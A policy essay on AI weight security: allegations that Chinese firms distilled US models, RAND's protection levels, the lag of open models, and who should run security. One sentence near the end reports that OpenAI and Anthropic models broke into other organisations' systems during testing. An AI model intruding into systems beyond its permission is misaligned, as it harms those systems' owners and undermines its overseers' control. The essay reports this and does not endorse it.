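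On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian agency that defends federal networks, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They called this the core of the companies' development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* list the main allegations:

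| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work and agents |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Coding, mathematics and agents |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agents |
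| Z.AI | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Reasoning |

The agencies said the companies had spread their requests over many accounts and used resellers that hid where the requests came from. MiniMax reportedly started using a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because the AI companies hold the records of who asked their models what. Some of the claims about DeepSeek are also hard to reconcile. The agencies said that distillation had helped to train its V3 and R1 models, and that the $5.6 million figure for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. But V3 and R1 first appeared around the start of 2025, before most of the American models on DeepSeek's list, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, so those models could have helped only with later versions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek had also said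 its figure covered just the final training run and not the research before it.

The claim about Fable 5 is disputed too. When a White House official first made it in July, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so training a frontier model on it in that time would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, puts the gap at 37 days. The dates probably differ because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on 12 June, days after its launch, and the government did not lift its export controls until 30 June. Moonshot would have had access to Fable 5 for a few days in June and about two weeks in July. That is far too short to build a model around Fable 5, but it may be long enough to train on some of its answers in the last stage.

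China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The charge of a double standard has some merit, because authors and artists are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. But the ministry was defending distillation more than denying that it happened. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

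The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. Large-scale distillation probably took place, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported it months earlier. How much it contributed to the Chinese models is far less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Kimi K3's coding result is a small counterexample, because the model beat one of those it was allegedly distilled from.

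The agencies advised developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information with each other, and quietly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

A rival can also copy the methods used to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect these "algorithmic insights", which range from the transformer, the design behind most large language models, to tricks for cleaning training data. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that halved its computing needs by stealing one technique would gain about eight months of ordinary progress.

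The RAND team consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 for weights. The experts rated methods that exploit people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An amateur with $1,000 is very unlikely to copy terabytes from a guarded server, but can go to a conference and get a researcher talking about their work.

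Ideas are harder to protect than files. A training method can exist in code, in internal documents and in the heads of everyone who works on it, so it can't be locked up in one place. Many engineers need it to do their jobs. Outsiders can infer some ideas by using the product, as happened with models that reason before they answer. The size of weights slows a thief down, but some of the most valuable ideas can be explained briefly. Workshop participants thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

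RAND's five levels for insights assume the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. They add to weight security and do not replace it, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods:

- Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good ordinary practice.
- Level 3 adds formal labels for sensitive information, divided networks and a programme to detect insiders.
- Levels 4 and 5 call for isolated, shielded buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

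The main defence from level 2 upwards is compartments, which become stricter at each level. For example, the team that works on training data might not learn how another team teaches the model to reason. This limits what one person can give away, but researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so compartments for insights hinder research more than compartments for weights would. RAND suggests a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

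The study rests on expert judgement, and no one has tested the levels against real attackers, but its central point is hard to dispute. Even a developer that protects its weights perfectly will lose many of its ideas, if only because staff change jobs. A rival would still have to train a model using those ideas, whereas it could use stolen weights immediately.

### How far behind open models are

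The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones is a rough measure of how fast capability spreads by all these routes, together with open developers' own research. Estimates vary with what the testers measure:

| Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | About 4 months |
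| CAISI, 2026 (DeepSeek V4 only) | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The newest figure comes from *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the gap between open and closed models. It found that the best open model for cyber tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. The two groups use different tests, so their results don't show whether the gap has since widened again. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 also covers a single model, and another open model may have been closer in some fields.

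All of these figures could understate the gap in practical use. thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, an independent assessment, put the model about six months behind overall and judged that it probably did better on benchmarks than in real use. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single number because open models catch up much faster in some skills than in others.

If a model is good at hacking, a thief who stole it on the day of its release could therefore expect an advantage of about half a year over anyone with an open model. Stealing it three months earlier, while only the developer had it, would extend that advantage to nine or ten months.

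The time open models take to catch up also gives a rough test for egress limits. Under a cap of one megabit per second, a thief who began copying a two-terabyte weight file on release day would finish at about the time an equally good open model appeared. A thief who first rounded the weights to shrink the file would still gain a lead of about five months, so a model especially dangerous in cyber attacks would need a cap several times tighter.

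Open models would probably fall further behind if American developers managed to stop distillation or if Chinese companies published fewer of their best models. A stolen model would then stay valuable for longer, so stopping distillation would make weight security more important.

### Unix, encryption and copied music

Alec Muffett, a British security engineer, thinks it is a mistake to try to hold on to weights at all. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, a reply to RAND's 2024 report, he argues that RAND's advice would suit a company's personnel records but is "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier models. He compares weights to Unix source code, encryption software, and copied music and films, all of which their owners or governments failed to control.

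Muffett knows the case of Unix best. AT&T owned this operating system and licensed its source code, which universities needed for research, under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions, and enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code. By about 1995 Linux, a free system that anyone could read and change, had become a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out. Muffett concludes that companies compete best by publishing their work and innovating faster than others, and that those who rely on governments to protect their lead will lose it.

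The comparison between model weights and earlier software, music and encryption is weaker on copying than it looks. AT&T gave its code to universities, and record companies sold recordings to millions of people, who needed them to play the music. LLaMA leaked in much the same way. But a developer that sells only a model's answers doesn't have to give customers anything they could use to rebuild the weights. With encryption, governments were trying to restrict methods that mathematicians had already published.

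Muffett's argument is stronger on imitation. Linux made the secrecy of Unix irrelevant without anyone stealing the code, and open-weight models do the same to closed ones. Unix got a serious free rival after about 20 years, while a closed AI model gets one in months. Weight security can't give a company or a country a permanent lead, so the prospect of one is a poor justification for it.

But it can gain time, which matters more for defence than for commerce. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If defenders have a closed model of the same ability six months earlier, they can use it to find and repair flaws and speed up their updates before criminals catch up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier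 cyber performance* reports that British testers therefore worry that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time. If a thief steals the weights on the first day, defenders lose the whole head start.

Stolen weights also give a thief more than the other routes do. The thief gets every skill the model has, including those that distillation tends to miss, and can escape the developer's restrictions. The thief can also distil the model far more thoroughly than a customer could, with no limit on questions and all of its reasoning visible, so guarding the weights gives some protection against distillation.

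The delay is valuable only if it lasts long enough to be useful and defenders use it. After Kimi K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up in frontier AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. If open models came within a few weeks of closed ones in every dangerous skill, it would be hard to justify spending years and billions of dollars protecting each new model's weights. But open models are still about half a year behind on cyber tasks, where an early theft could do some of the most harm.

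## Who should run the security: companies, licensed contractors or the state

Good security can keep a dangerous model away from thieves for the six months or so before open models catch up. That delay protects everyone a thief might have harmed, but the company that owns the model pays for it. People who agree that weights need guarding therefore disagree about who should run the security. Some would leave it to the companies, with government help, some would license and inspect the companies like defence contractors, and others want the state to take over.

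### Company control with government help

AI companies know their own systems, can change a control on the day they find a weakness, and hire from all over the world. If they ran the security, the government would supply only what they can't get for themselves, mainly intelligence about attackers and deeper checks on staff.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, come close to this position. They want security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak weights on principle, but call security against a superpower "implausible". Reaching that level could take years. It would also mean removing many researchers who are Chinese nationals and moving the remaining researchers to an isolated site. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They think the public release of a model that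 could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are more likely to use such weapons.

The government would require test break-ins, share what it knows about spies' methods, and loosen the laws that limit background checks. It would also tell AI companies about people whom other developers had fired as serious security risks.

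The weak point of this plan is its distinction between states and criminals. The iPhone hacking kit that Google tracked in 2025 reached both suspected state spies and ordinary thieves. A state that stole a model would have reasons to guard it, but might do so badly.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) makes a broader case for leaving companies in charge. Thierer argues that competing firms find out by trial which ideas work, whereas officials have to choose in advance. That is a good argument about products, but it works less well for weight security because customers can't see which companies have good security.

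Companies also have too little reason to pay for strong security. Suppose, with invented figures, that better protection costs a developer $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 20 to 10 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion in lost sales, the protection saves it an average of $1 billion a year, so the developer loses money by buying it. If the theft would also do $30 billion of harm to other people, the protection saves an average of $4 billion a year in total, twice what it costs.

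Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, argued in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, or in some cases SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, so any company that paid for it alone would fall behind its rivals.

Some private firms do keep valuable secrets. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) mentions trading firms whose staff could give away the whole business in an hour's conversation, yet rarely do. But those firms bear nearly all of the loss themselves if a secret gets out, so they have a strong incentive to pay for protection.

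### Licensed contractors

Under a licence, companies would still own and sell their models, but the law would set security duties and a regulator would check that companies met them. Supporters say this solves the incentive problem, because every rival has to bear the same costs. Licensing also lets companies keep their engineers and investors. The United States already has such a programme for private firms that hold state secrets.

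Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a system could grow out of reporting rules. It would apply to models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and each duty would become stricter as models improved:

- Companies first notify the government of a large training run, and later need its approval.
- They first describe how they protect their weights, and later have to meet set levels such as RAND's.
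- They first report their large data centres, and later admit auditors and inspectors.
- They first share the results of safety tests, and later need permission to release risky models.

A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. This is a much stronger penalty than losing government contracts.

The licence is the first of Belfield's four institutions. The second is an international agency that would check national regulators, as the IAEA checks civilian nuclear sites. The third is an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept those checks, and the fourth is a joint project between the United States, its allies and the companies.

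American officials already have some of the powers they would need. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June order against Anthropic was a letter telling one company that it needed a licence, so the Commerce Department didn't have to write a general rule first. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, Congress has also told the Pentagon to put physical and cyber security requirements into its AI purchasing. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) adds that the resulting rules must cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The rules apply only to companies that want to do business with the Pentagon.

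The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a weaker basis for government-run security than people often assume. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. But Belfield notes that it mainly lets the government have its orders filled first, which is far short of the authority to run a company's security.

A general duty to meet a security level, with inspections and fines, would need a new law, and so would compulsory approval of training runs. Vetting needs government action too, because American employers can't turn away non-citizens for being non-citizens unless the government requires it. Several bills would supply parts of this:

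- U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", whether or not anyone gets hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, companies would have 72 hours to report one.
- A bill described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* would make developers provide weights, and the software to run them, for testing by the NSA. It would not make release depend on the result.
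- An earlier bill would create a compulsory Energy Department programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

The first of these would do the most for security because it would close the gap in California's law on reporting thefts. The other two could improve testing, but any copy of the weights that officials took away would also need guarding. A licence could avoid this by requiring inspectors to examine the weights where they are stored.

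### State direction

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay started much of the current argument for state control. OpenAI had fired him that spring, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote a memo criticising its security. He argues that only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres like military bases, and draw on what the NSA knows about state hackers. An unnamed security expert told him that even if companies made an all-out effort, China could probably still steal the weights by making the theft its top priority. The expert said that getting the chance of theft below 10 per cent would take something close to a government project.

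He also answers the objection that strict security would slow American research. If it slowed every developer by 10 per cent, he argues, the country would still keep nine tenths of its progress as a lead over China, but it would keep none if China stole everything. The reasoning is sound, but the real choice is seldom between 90 per cent and nothing, and China can narrow the gap through distillation and its own research even if the weights are secure.

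His list of measures goes well beyond the draft SL5 standard. All research staff would work in SCIFs, and the machines that run finished models would be as isolated as those that train them. It is hard to see how anyone could sell the public access to a model that isolated.

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year working out what a state project would involve and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Their best argument is that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does, because Chinese agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies are not allowed to. They want construction of a secure data centre to start early, since it takes years, but admit that the centre would probably have to use Chinese-made components that could hide back doors.

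They also report that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If that is true, the lack of any publicly confirmed theft is little evidence that the weights are safe. But the insiders are anonymous, and outsiders can't check the claim.

Governments have lost many secrets of their own, as Aschenbrenner concedes. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose plans Chinese hackers stole by starting with the less secure of its many contractors. The theft is awkward for Belfield, who models his proposed allied project on the F-35 programme. He ranks a purely national project first for security, an allied one second and private companies last. He would keep the allied project's machines in the United States, under American security. That would help, but each partner would still add people and networks that a spy could target.

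But Belfield ranks a national project last for avoiding races between countries, keeping the peace and resisting misuse by whoever controls it. These rankings are also his own judgements.

### Staff and outside researchers

A state project would lose the most staff. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup". Los Alamos could isolate its scientists during a world war, when they had few other places to work.

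Developers would lose fewer people under a licence, especially if it applied only to those with direct access to weights. It would bind every large American developer, so an engineer could escape it only by going abroad or joining a firm too small to need one. Developers would lose the fewest people under company control, but partly because they would ask less of their staff.

Secrecy would also shut out independent safety researchers, who can do a lot by querying a model without holding its weights. A state project might not let people without clearances do even that, or publish what they found. Belfield points out that Cold War secrecy helped American officials believe in a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that didn't exist. He suggests protecting whistleblowers and giving Congress and the courts strong oversight powers. Under company control, outsiders can test a model only if its owner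 agrees. A licence to hold the weights could require the holder to give qualified testers access.

### Who would hold the power

Company control leaves a few executives in charge of very capable systems, while a state project would give that power to the president and a small group of officials. In a dispute in February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. The same evening, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the government from finding another supplier, but it made the disagreement public, and in a state project there might have been no company to refuse.

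Harris and Harris take this danger seriously and propose controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person could use a superintelligent system unchecked. This is an odd model, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent either, because, as Belfield notes, its funding was kept secret from Congress and the vice-president.

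Some people want public ownership for reasons largely unrelated to theft. Thierer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies, and that Trump administration officials had held early talks with companies about shares or profits. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". A government that owned part of a company would be a poor choice to inspect it, because the government would lose money if it found the security inadequate and ordered a halt.

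Licensing can also concentrate power if officials can grant or refuse licences as they like. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August 2026 that the United States already had a "de facto AI model licensing system" under the president's control, and that Congress should replace it with clear legal requirements. Published standards and a right to appeal to the courts would remove much of this danger.

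### Rivals and foreign companies

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state project would invite attack. A huge compound in the desert would be visible from space, and China would try to stop its rival from gaining a permanent advantage. It could corrupt the training data, disable the cooling or, at the extreme, fire missiles. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also advise against hardening data centres, because a rival might take that as a bid for dominance.

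Private data centres are just as easy to see and to hit, so some of this risk exists already. State ownership would still make a project look more military, and the added secrecy would make peaceful intentions harder to prove. Belfield expects that including allies would reassure China somewhat, because a surprise attack is hard to plan with so many partners watching.

No American arrangement can directly bind developers in China or France. Belfield would reach them through the chip supply, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite years of American chip controls. Heavy-handed rules might even help them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that each new American power over releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones that Washington can't switch off, more attractive to foreign customers.

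According to the same article, China is unlikely to seize its own AI companies. Beijing can already steer them through registration rules, public contracts and access to computing power, and a takeover might drive away researchers it needs. The US government would have to worry even more about losing researchers if it took over American AI companies.

A licence limited to the weights of the most capable models, combined with government intelligence and help with vetting, therefore seems the best of these arrangements. A well-run state project might stop more of the most sophisticated attacks by states, but it would mean losing more staff, openness and trust abroad, and governments' own security failures are a reason to doubt it would be well run. The licence would work only if inspectors understood AI systems and carried out their inspections.

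### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States has parts of the first two arrangements, but no law establishes either. In May 2026 the leading companies were cooperating with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That month, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test powerful models. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "chafed" at reviews they saw as inconsistent.

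On 4 August officials met AI companies at the White House to discuss the voluntary review framework the president had ordered in June. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms as attending, and *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) adds Google. Shortly before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The White House said it had no plans to publish the framework, so only the companies that chose to take part would know its details.

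Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. A Semafor columnist was less alarmed and thought there was not yet much of a framework to hide. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing test questions would help companies train for them. But rivals and courts can't tell whether officials are applying the rules fairly unless they know the rules.

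Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials had told the companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models, which were exempt at the time. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the final version was still unpublished. The testers' independence also came into question in November, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, had been told to report informally to a White House office.

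Nothing reported about the talks suggests that companies agreed on a common standard for guarding their weights. The help they get from government may also lapse. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February Congress extended the law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but only until the end of September. A House bill would renew the law and have the Government Accountability Office audit how well companies protect their weights.

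The Cairo Review argues that the United States is moving towards an arrangement like the one in its defence industry, with private owners, security-cleared staff, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It predicts full nationalisation only after a shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous training run that officials learned about too late. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as one response to superintelligence.
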